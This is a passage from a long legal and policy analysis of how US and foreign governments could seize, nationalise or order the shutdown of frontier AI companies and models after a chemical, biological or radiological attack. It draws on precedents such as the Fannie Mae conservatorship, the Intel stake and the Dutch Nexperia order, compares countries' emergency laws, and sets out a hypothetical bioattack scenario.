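In 2012 the agency and the Treasury agreed that the Treasury would receive nearly all of the companies' future profits. Shareholders sued, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claim that the agency had exceeded its powers as conservator. The statute let the agency act in its own interest, and so in the public's, even at the shareholders' expense. It also barred judges from interfering with a conservator that stayed within its powers. The Court held separately that the President must be free to dismiss the agency's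 director, so the conservator of an AI company would probably answer to the White House as well. In 2022 the Federal Circuit rejected a claim for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, partly because the companies had lost any right to keep the government out of their finances.

If the government distrusted an AI company's managers after an attack, a similar statute would serve it much better than any law now in force. Congress could list the grounds for a takeover, such as defying a shutdown order or destroying records, and let officials appoint a manager the same day. Like the housing statute, the law could give the company 30 days to ask a court to remove the conservator. The government would not have to buy the company first, though it might owe compensation for the period of control, as it did to the coal-mine owners.

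An AI company has no federal charter and no examiners who have inspected its books for years, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did, so its conservator would start out knowing much less. Its investors would also have a better claim to compensation than Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's, especially if Congress passed the conservatorship law after the attack and applied it to people who had bought shares with no warning of it. A conservatorship can also be very hard to end. When the Trump administration bought a stake in Intel in 2025, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had been under government control for almost 17 years.

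### Intel, 2025: a stake by agreement

Under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, the Commerce Department awarded Intel nearly $8 billion in grants, and the Pentagon added about $3 billion. Intel then fell behind on its factories. On 22 August 2025 Trump announced that the government would put $8.9 billion into the company, mostly grant money it had not yet paid, in exchange for 9.9% of the shares. The government took no board seat. As Lawfare explains, the Commerce Department also sped up the payments and released Intel from its obligations under the grant as far as the law allowed.

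The legal basis for the Intel stake is disputed because the CHIPS Act neither authorises the Commerce Department to take shares nor forbids it. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment in 2022 to require grant recipients to give the government equity or the right to buy it, but the Senate did not adopt the amendment. The administration can point to a broad clause that lets the department make "other transactions" on terms it thinks appropriate. Lawfare judges that the deal probably complies with the Act's text but not its purpose, since Congress wanted factories for its money. A majority stake would be harder to defend because a 1945 statute requires specific authorisation from Congress before an agency can acquire a corporation to act as an agency.

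Nobody has stopped these purchases. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals in Trump's second term that involve shares or rights to buy them, costing about $30 billion in total. The Intel holding was worth as much as $61 billion, and about $41 billion after the share price fell.

Intel gave up shares and was released from its obligations to build factories. After an attack, officials could similarly offer to spare an AI company from a shutdown order in exchange for shares. If that order rested on export controls, a direct swap would be hard to defend in court, because the export-control statute forbids the government from charging a fee to process a licence. But the company would have agreed to the swap, and its shareholders could find it hard to sue after *Starr*.

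A stake like the one in Intel would not let officials block a model, because the government is a minority shareholder with no board seat. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel would be a more useful precedent after a CBR incident. It gives the government a permanent veto over certain decisions, and the administration obtained it in 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese firm buy the steelmaker. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the administration has used it to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A golden share in an AI company could include a veto over releasing weights and a right to suspend a model.

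The committee that negotiated the U.S. Steel share reviews foreign investments in American companies, so it has no power over a developer without such an investment. Anthropic's foreign investors might allow the committee to intervene, but a judge would expect any conditions to concern those investors, not a terrorist's use of a chatbot.

### Would an AI company need rescuing?

Anthropic would not be in AIG's position the week after an attack. It raised $119.5 billion in November from its stock market flotation and a private sale of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). It has committed to spend more than $70 billion on computing power over the next 12 months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The money it raised would cover that bill even if it earned nothing for the year, though it would also have salaries and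 other costs. Its directors would therefore have no reason to hand over four fifths of the company within a day, as AIG's directors did.

OpenAI's finances are tighter. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding share awards to staff, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reports that the company then raised another $15 billion, half of what it first sought. That would cover about four months of such losses, although OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March.

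Both companies depend on investors staying confident for years. Business Today reports that Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026 and has committed to more than $450 billion of computing costs by 2030. (It attributes the loss largely to computing, but the computing bill for the whole of the next year is only about $70 billion, so part of the loss may be an accounting charge.) If investigators linked one of Anthropic's models to a massacre, customers might leave, victims' families would sue, and new investors might stay away. A long shutdown order would also cut off revenue. The government could thus bring a healthy company to the point AIG had reached, but this would take months, and the emergency that justified the order might be over by then.

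### What it would cost to buy them

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's shares reached $122.18, giving it a market value of roughly $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That figure probably leaves out shares that staff and investors have a right to receive later. The IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*) seems to include them. With those shares included, the December price implies a value of about $2.2 trillion, and a buyer of the whole company would have to pay for them too. OpenAI's latest private valuation is $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), though reports differ on how much it raised.

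The federal government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025 and borrowed roughly $1.8 trillion of it. The table compares several purchases with that year's spending.

| Purchase | Approximate cost | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic | $1.63–2.2 trillion | 23–31% |
| All of OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 18% |
| Both companies | $2.9–3.5 trillion | 41–49% |
| 9.9% of Anthropic, as with Intel | $160–220 billion | 2–3% |
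| 5% of OpenAI | $63 billion | 1% |

The government would own valuable shares afterwards, so it would not lose all of this money. But much of the shares' value depends on researchers who could resign the day after the sale. Even the smallest purchase in the table would cost twice as much as all 43 of the administration's deals so far combined.

The President could not spend such sums without Congress. He also lacks a general power to make shareholders sell, because the main federal condemnation statute covers land. Buying most of the shares might not give the government control, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and Anthropic set up a trust with the power to choose most of its board. A nationalisation act would have to override those arrangements expressly.

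### Would an attack lower the price?

When the government takes property, it normally owes the market value on the date of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. If investors valued a company less because its model had helped a murderer, the court would use the lower price. Fear of lawsuits from the victims would also lower the price, since any buyer would consider that risk.

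The government may not pay less for property because its own threat to take it lowered the value. The Supreme Court said so in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), a case about land for a dam and reservoir. Suppose Anthropic's shares dropped by a third on the day of an attack and by another third when the President announced a takeover. Only the first drop should reduce the compensation. In practice the two would overlap, because investors would start to guess at a takeover as soon as they heard about the attack, and each side would hire economists to separate them.

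If the government had already ordered a shutdown, its lawyers would say that nobody would pay much for a model that was illegal to sell, much as Wheeler had said that AIG's shares were worthless without the loan. The company would reply that officials had issued the order to get the company cheaply. That claim would be convincing if the takeover followed within days, but weak if the order had applied to every developer of similar models.

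The choice of date could matter more than any of these arguments. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and stood at $122.18 eight days later, although no attack took place in that time. Counting all shares, the company's value differed by almost $900 billion between the two dates.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic and OpenAI at least have their own shares and valuations, but Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is part of Alphabet, and nobody can buy shares in it separately. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on chips it designs, in data centres that also serve its search engine and email. Many of the same engineers and systems support both the models and these other services. Meta similarly builds its models into its existing apps. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon and was worth $1.77 trillion when it went public in June, according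 to Business Today.

A government that wanted only Alphabet's AI unit would have to decide which staff, chips and software belonged to the unit, and Alphabet would contest each decision. The unit's value would be uncertain because it has no market price. When the government takes part of a property, courts also require it to pay for damage to the rest, so Alphabet could claim for any harm to its search business as well as the value of the unit. Taking all of Alphabet would avoid the separation but give the government a search engine, a video site and a cloud company that it had no reason to own.

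An order against a particular model avoids most of this, because officials can tell Google to withdraw one version of Gemini without deciding which parts of the company belong to the AI laboratory. If several developers' models had the same dangerous ability, nationalisation would be easiest to carry out against the independent laboratories and would leave their larger rivals alone.

### Proposals for public ownership

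Most of the recent proposals aim to share wealth rather than prevent attacks. On 18 June 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants* puts the resulting fund at $7 trillion, with a 5% annual dividend that would pay every American just over $1,000. The companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total, so most of the money would have to come from giants such as Alphabet rather than from Anthropic and OpenAI.

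The tax is meant to let the government acquire the shares without buying them. Companies would argue that it is a taking, or a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill's drafters seem to have expected the second objection. Thomson Reuters describes the levy as a tax on "systemically important AI activity", and a tax on an activity does not have to be divided among the states by population. No court has considered a levy of half a company's shares, and the companies would have a serious case.

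A seven-member commission, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. The commission would have great influence over the choice of directors, but this would be a slow way to respond to an attack, because shareholders elect boards at meetings and do not themselves decide which questions a model refuses.

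Trump has shown interest in smaller stakes. On 5 June he raised the idea of shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%, according to reports in July. A person familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had held no such talks. When *TIME* asked Trump again this autumn about taking stakes like the one in Intel, he answered "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, opposes the idea and called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The new Democratic majority improves the chances of some bill on public ownership, but one that took half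 of each company would still face a filibuster and probably a veto.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), mentions nationalisation but would not authorise a takeover. Senator Hawley introduced it with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, on 29 September 2025. It would create a Department of Energy programme to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The programme would also propose options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across most tasks, work independently for long periods and possibly change itself to escape control, so a CBR attack with an ordinary chatbot would not trigger the clause.

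If the bill became law, a company could use the clause against a President who seized it. By asking for a list of options, Congress would imply that it meant to choose among them itself, which would help place the seizure in the lowest category of Justice Jackson's scheme. A different section would help investigators more. It would require developers to give the Energy Secretary their code, training data and weights on request, and bar them from releasing a model until they complied. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. Officials could then study a suspect model without taking over the company.

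### For and against ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a case for government ownership that would fit a company ruined by an attack. They point out that the founders of both companies feared what corporations would do with AI, and argue that market incentives then turned the companies into the kind of corporation the founders had feared. On this view, replacing the managers would not be enough, because investors would put the same pressure on the next ones. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict that AI will destroy livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair.

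The left is divided on nationalization. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers want AI in order to make labour cheaper and that changing the owner would not alter that. A similar doubt applies to safety, since a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is just as dangerous under state ownership unless the state guards it better or uses it less.

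The R Street Institute argues that under government ownership, officials would choose which firms and designs to support, firms would compete for officials' favour, and new rivals would find it harder to enter the market. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes and protected the airlines so much that President Carter's own regulator, Alfred Kahn, decided it should be abolished. The think tank also worries about speech, because a government with shares in a company could press it to change its models' answers. These are good objections to permanent ownership. They are weaker against a conservatorship that ends after two months, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show why a promise to give up control may not reassure anyone.

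Ownership could also make a government slower to act. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a state with shares in an AI company may be less willing to investigate it or hold it liable. If the government owned 9.9% of Anthropic, a 10% fall in the share price could cost it around $20 billion, and a shutdown order might easily cause such a fall. Kalash would put public stakes in a separate fund with limited or no voting rights, kept apart from the officials who regulate AI. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but a fund with no votes would give officials no control over a model in an emergency.

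Cheng and Katzke, two AI governance researchers, predicted in 2024 that the US government would seek control of AI companies mostly without owning them, which they called "soft nationalisation". They expected a gradual escalation much like the one the Cairo Review predicts, with measures such as vetting a developer's customers, restricting its staff and computing power, and supervising its management. They argue that officials care about national security uses of AI and can control those without running a consumer chatbot business.

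Events since then mostly support Cheng and Katzke's prediction. In June the Commerce Department got two Anthropic models taken offline without owning any shares in the company, and the government's one-tenth stake in Intel did not come with a board seat. Cheng and Katzke also expected America's attachment to free markets to limit public ownership, which looks less certain after 43 equity deals. Their prediction would be most likely to fail if an attack convinced officials that no private company should hold such a model. The legal obstacles and the price would then matter less, because Congress can change the law and borrow the money. If officials only wanted the model to stop answering certain questions, they would not need to buy the company.

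## The Dutch takeover of Nexperia, and emergency powers outside Washington

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of the main decisions of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, without buying any shares. Vincent Karremans, the Minister of Economic Affairs, used a 1952 statute that no minister had invoked before. The order protected Nexperia's operations in Europe, but China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plants, and carmakers ran short of chips. A frontier AI company can also have servers and staff in several countries, and most of those countries' governments have their own emergency powers.

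### A veto without ownership

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on a US trade blacklist since December 2024. Karremans acted a day after Washington extended the blacklist's restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025). In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, he denied acting on any other country's instructions. He wrote that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had improperly moved production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company Zhang owned. Zhang's lawyers later told a court that he had been trying to guide Nexperia through geopolitical trouble.

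For up to a year, Nexperia needed the government's approval to relocate parts of its business, dismiss executives or make other major decisions. The minister could also reverse decisions. The factories kept operating as usual. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) explains that the company could challenge the order in court but that doing so would not suspend it.

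The statute, the Goods Availability Act, would suit some AI cases surprisingly well. Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952) defines goods to include intangible property, which could well cover model weights. A minister can require an owner to comply at a place outside the Netherlands, and the state must compensate owners for losses the order causes. Wilful disobedience carries up to two years in prison. The original text required a war, a threat of war or related circumstances, but the version Karremans applied covers preparation for emergencies in general.

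The Dutch Goods Availability Act is meant to keep goods available, so a minister could use it to stop a developer from deleting its model weights or moving them abroad, but would struggle to use it to take a model offline. American officials would have much the same trouble with the Defense Production Act.

The order left Zhang in his job. A week later, the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run, suspended him at the request of some of Nexperia's own directors. It also appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator.

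The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the court case "completely separate" from the order. Karremans was franker in his answers to parliament that December, *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (2025). He explained that the order worked through head office's authority over its subsidiaries, so the board's cooperation mattered a great deal. This was partly why the state had joined the court case and supported the directors' request.

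American company law has no equally convenient procedure. A Delaware court can appoint a custodian if a company's directors are deadlocked, but a customer's use of a model in an attack would not meet that condition.

### China's response

Nexperia makes much of its silicon in Europe and packages most of its chips in Asia. The head of its Chinese unit told Yicai Global that about 70% of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, before the dispute (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). In October 2025 China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Honda had to stop making some of its cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Nissan cut output at two factories.

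A member of parliament asked Karremans why an order meant to keep chips available in Europe had helped make them scarce. He replied that Europe would otherwise have lost the capacity to make such chips altogether. He may be right about the long run, but the carmakers needed chips that month. He had known beforehand that China might react badly to the order, and had told Beijing about it as soon as he could.

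China eased the ban after President Trump met President Xi at the end of October. On 19 November, Karremans suspended the order 50 days after issuing it, citing China's steps to restore supply. The Enterprise Chamber's measures stayed in force, and Wingtech still could not vote most of its shares. Jacobs, in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*, described the suspension as returning the company to Wingtech, which was wrong in practice.

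### One company, two courts

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended. By then the Chinese unit had complained that head office had stopped sending it silicon wafers, and head office had complained that the Chinese unit was ignoring its instructions. The Chinese unit found wafers elsewhere and had largely rebuilt its own supply chain by September.

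Courts in China and the Netherlands have since issued conflicting orders. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia companies and managers in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. A court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets in August. On 2 November it barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of 100,000 yuan a day, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). Nexperia then announced a lawsuit against Wingtech in the Netherlands, where Wingtech says it is seeking $2 billion.

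On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. Wingtech says the fines could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech intends to appeal and insists that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

The officials the Dutch court appointed are now looking for investors. Wingtech claims they proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of the rest. The officials deny that they are seeking to divide Nexperia, but they admit that Wingtech already controls the Chinese subsidiaries. Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* reports that Wingtech also wants $8 billion from the Dutch state, though legal experts think an award of that size is highly unlikely.

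### When the servers are in another country

Karremans could give lawful orders to the head office in Nijmegen, but the managers in Dongguan could ignore head office, and a Chinese court would protect them. A shutdown order to an American developer would have the same problem if the model also ran in a foreign data centre and the operator or the host government wanted to keep it running. A host government might have good reasons to refuse, for instance if its hospitals relied on the model.

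The developer can often cut off a distant server remotely by cancelling the passwords and keys the server needs, an advantage over Nexperia, which would need someone on site to close a factory. But if the local operator had already copied the weights in a usable form, it would need nothing more from the developer except perhaps updates, whereas Nexperia's Dongguan plant had to find new wafers. An AI company could therefore split faster than Nexperia did, and officials would be wise to have the developer cancel foreign access before they announced a takeover.

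A foreign government that tried to seize an American developer would probably gain even less. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British officials could take over its offices and give orders to its staff there. But Google would still have the Gemini weights on servers in other countries. Washington could also retaliate, as China did, and its June order, which cut off every foreign user of Claude Fable 5 overnight, shows how.

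### Britain: almost any rule, for 30 days

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary emergency regulations that can do nearly anything an act of Parliament could. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay, so they could be in force within hours.

The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes illness, loss of life and disruption of health services. A mass panic that overwhelmed hospitals could therefore qualify even if nobody had died, which makes the British law unusually easy to use after a false alarm. Ministers must also be satisfied that new rules are urgently needed and that existing law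 would be too slow or too weak.

The regulations can let officials requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation", and can prohibit specified activities. A minister could order a company to stop serving a model in Britain or take over a data centre there. The regulations lapse after 30 days, but ministers can make new ones. They also lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them.

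Courts can strike down emergency regulations that breach the Human Rights Act. The Act protects companies' property as well as people's, so permanent confiscation without compensation would be very hard to defend. A requirement to stop serving a model for a month would be much easier to defend, because the regulations need only be proportionate to the danger. Breaking the regulations carries at most three months in prison, which seems light compared with the 20 years that American export law allows.

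The government did not use these powers even in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new act. A cyber security bill it introduced in November 2025 offers a narrower route. As introduced, the bill would regulate large data centres and let ministers direct their operators on national security grounds. But it addresses attacks on computer networks and failures of them, so it is poorly suited to a case where a data centre is working normally and a customer asks a model about nerve agents.

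### The European Union: an order to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a law written for a dangerous general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

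The Commission would usually take several steps first. It can demand documents, and then test the model through the developer's interface or ask for the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such a test by warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then open what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the developer may offer changes that the Commission makes binding. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure.

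The Commission could skip much of this after an attack. The Act makes the dialogue optional and waives the ten days if urgent risks to health or safety leave no time for a hearing. It requires an evaluation before the Commission demands safety changes but does not mention one for withdrawal. The company could argue that it would be absurd to require less evidence for withdrawal than for safety changes. A careful Commission would run at least a quick test, which could be done in days if the developer cooperated.

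The Commission might also learn of the model's role late. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares with Chinese and American rules. The code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death.

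The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever its servers are. But a withdrawal would cover only the European market, and Europeans who disguised their location might still be able to use the model. The Act provides no compensation, so a company seeking it would have to prove in the EU's courts that the Commission had committed a serious breach of the law. The company could ask those courts to suspend the measure in the meantime. A member state that found the Commission too slow could try its own emergency law, as the Netherlands did with Nexperia.

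### China: emergency powers and everyday leverage

China's Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, applies to natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public security. It has no separate category for AI, but almost any CBR incident would fall into one of these four. Governments from county level upwards can requisition equipment, facilities and premises, but must return them afterwards and pay fair and reasonable compensation. They can also prohibit the use of equipment and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse, which is similar to ordering a shutdown and does not require the government to take possession of anything.

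China has started to plan specifically for AI emergencies. In February 2025 its national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks to monitor and prevent. That September a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

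Zhang and colleagues think this planning is still inadequate in the areas most important for a CBR attack. The existing rules mainly cover forbidden content and ordinary security failures. The researchers recommend that China require developers to test models for catastrophic abilities and decide in advance what to do if they find them. Several of the researchers work at Chinese universities, and they are trying to persuade Chinese regulators, so they may understate the system's faults.

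Beijing would rarely need the emergency law to make a company comply. Developers of public-facing models already have to register them and pass a security assessment before release, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The Cairo Review argues that the state has so many ways to steer AI companies that it has little reason to seize one, and that a takeover could drive away the engineers the state depends on. After an attack in China, a phone call from the regulator would probably be enough to shut down a hosted Chinese model the same day.

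The rules let regulators have a foreign AI service blocked inside China, but regulators cannot make an American company switch it off elsewhere. Beijing also could not recall the Chinese open-weight models that people abroad have downloaded.

### California, Texas and New York

American governors also have emergency powers, and those of California's governor matter most because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters there. Under the California Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when a disaster or "extreme peril" to people or property is too much for local authorities to handle. The Act's examples include epidemics, riots and cyberterrorism. A chemical attack would clearly qualify, but a panic with no real release might not, because the peril must exist.

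The governor can then "commandeer or utilize any private property or personnel" that the response requires, and the state must pay their reasonable value. The power over personnel matters because a company's engineers may be more useful in an emergency than its buildings. No court has decided whether a governor could use this power to compel programmers to change a model. The Act forbids the governor to commandeer newspapers, news wire services, and radio and television stations. An AI company might ask for the same protection, but the Act does not list anything like a chatbot.

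The governor can also suspend regulatory statutes and issue orders with the force of law. In 2021, a state appeals court upheld that power to make new rules in a case about the COVID-19 emergency. The Act sets no fixed time limit, so an emergency lasts until the governor or the legislature ends it. California's COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years.

A California order would have the same weakness as Karremans's. It would reach the executives in San Francisco, but many of the servers are in other states. OpenAI, for example, uses a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas. The governor of Texas could commandeer that building under Texas law, which also requires compensation and limits each declaration to 30 days unless the governor renews it. Neither governor can give orders in the other's state. A valid federal order would override both, so California could not lawfully shut down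 a model that the President had ordered kept running for vaccine research.

SB 53 may be California's more useful law after an attack. It has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. They normally have 15 days, but must tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law lets officials shut a model down.

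SB 53 requires developers to report misuse of a model only when harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Tokyo sarin attack would have met that test, but the anthrax letters, which made 22 people ill, would not have met the casualty threshold. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A developer could decide that it had nothing to report because the attacker got no new information from its model, long before anyone outside the company could check. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to report a suspected link and leaving investigators to determine whether the model made the attacker more capable.

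The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants states to restrict governors' emergency powers before an AI emergency, when someone might be tempted to abuse them. Under its proposal, a governor would need objective findings to declare an emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, and public anxiety would not be enough. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each extension would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also deny governors the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property and suspending unrelated laws.

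The time limits are sensible in light of the experience of 2020. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days. The proposed trigger is more doubtful. Cato maintains that its reforms would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours, but an independent body could hardly establish a model's role in a poisoning that quickly. A better rule would let the governor act at once on a plausible link and require the independent finding before the first extension. That rule would also address mass panic, because an order based only on fear would expire within two weeks.

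### The powers compared

| Law | Trigger | Speed | Duration | Compensation | Servers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Goods might become unavailable in an emergency | Immediate | Up to a year for Nexperia | The state pays for losses | Can order the owner to act abroad, if local managers obey |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Serious threat to welfare, the environment or security | Hours | 30 days, renewable, with Parliament's approval | Optional, subject to human rights law | Can restrict use in Britain |
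| EU AI Act | A breach of the rules on general-purpose models, or a serious risk from one | Probably weeks, or days if urgent | No fixed limit | None for a lawful measure | Can fine the developer, but removes the model only from the EU market |
| China's Emergency Response Law | An incident that causes or threatens serious harm to society | Hours | Until the emergency ends | Fair and reasonable, for requisitioned property | None, though other rules allow blocking inside China |
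| California Emergency Services Act | Disaster or extreme peril beyond local control | Hours | Until the governor or legislature ends it | Reasonable value of commandeered property | Only through people and companies in California |

Britain has the broadest law of the democracies, but the EU's would be easier to defend in court over several months because legislators wrote it for this kind of product. The British and Chinese laws would be the easiest to use after a mass panic.

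None of these governments could take an American model offline worldwide without help from its developer or from Washington. Even the US government might need help if copies ran on foreign servers. Karremans contacted Germany and Britain very early because Nexperia had factories there and he wanted both countries to supervise compliance with his order. Otherwise he told as few people as possible, because he feared a leak would set off the transfers he was trying to prevent. Officials planning to secure a model's weights would also have to choose whom to warn, and they might have only an hour to decide.

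## A worked example: a biological attack and the orders that follow

After a biological attack linked to an AI model, the US government could probably get a hosted model switched off within a day and delay publication of new weights for a few weeks. If it seized the developer without consent, it would probably lose in court, and if it won, it would struggle to run the company. The attack in this example is invented to show how one order might lead to the next.

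### The hypothetical

In May 2027 someone releases a pathogen in a large American city, and about 200 people die within a month. On the day officials announce that the release was deliberate, news outlets report that the suspect, who is still at large, had asked a hosted model for help and kept an open-weight model on a laptop. Harlow, a frontier AI company in San Francisco, runs the hosted model. Orton, another American company, published the open-weight model a year earlier and is about to publish a more capable one. Congress still has not passed a law on shutting models down.

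The attack and both companies are hypothetical, and the responses of officials, companies and judges are inferred from the earlier cases. A lone attacker is a reasonable assumption. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues warn in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) that AI and cheaper DNA synthesis are giving new actors capabilities that only state programmes used to have.

The timeline starts with the announcement, not the release, because people fall ill some time after exposure. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *New Bioweapons Part 2* gives this delay as one reason it is hard to tell who carried out a biological attack.

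### How a judge would apply the injunction test

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), anyone who asked a court to suspend one of these orders would have to show that they were likely to win the case, that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without the suspension, that the balance of hardships favored them, and that the suspension was in the public interest.

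In that case environmental groups sued the Navy over sonar training off southern California, saying it injured whales and dolphins. Lower courts ordered the Navy to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to reduce the sonar's power in certain sea conditions. The Supreme Court lifted both restrictions. It held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough to justify such an order, and criticised the trial judge for covering the hardships and the public interest in a single sentence. It gave great weight to written statements from senior officers, who said the restrictions would make the training unrealistic.

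The Court did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law. A judge can therefore leave a possibly illegal order in force if the public interest in it is strong enough. The D.C. Circuit did this in April 2026, when it left one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic in force without considering whether it was lawful. The court called the suspension Anthropic wanted "a substantial judicial imposition on military operations" (order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, the judges accepted that Anthropic could never recover its lost revenue from the government, but doubted that the Pentagon had silenced the company, citing its chief executive's boast that it was "#2 in the App Store now!"

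Anthropic won its injunction in San Francisco partly because the order cost the government almost nothing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) set a bond of only $100 because officials had not shown that the injunction would cause them any expense. Asking a court to block a shutdown would be a much bigger request, because the injunction would put a suspect model back online.

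After an attack, the government would submit statements from the FBI and health officials. The courts would probably defer to them about the pathogen almost as much as the Supreme Court deferred to the admirals about submarines. Judges would have less reason to defer to a health official on what a chatbot can do, and Harlow's engineers could contradict the government on that point.

### The first day

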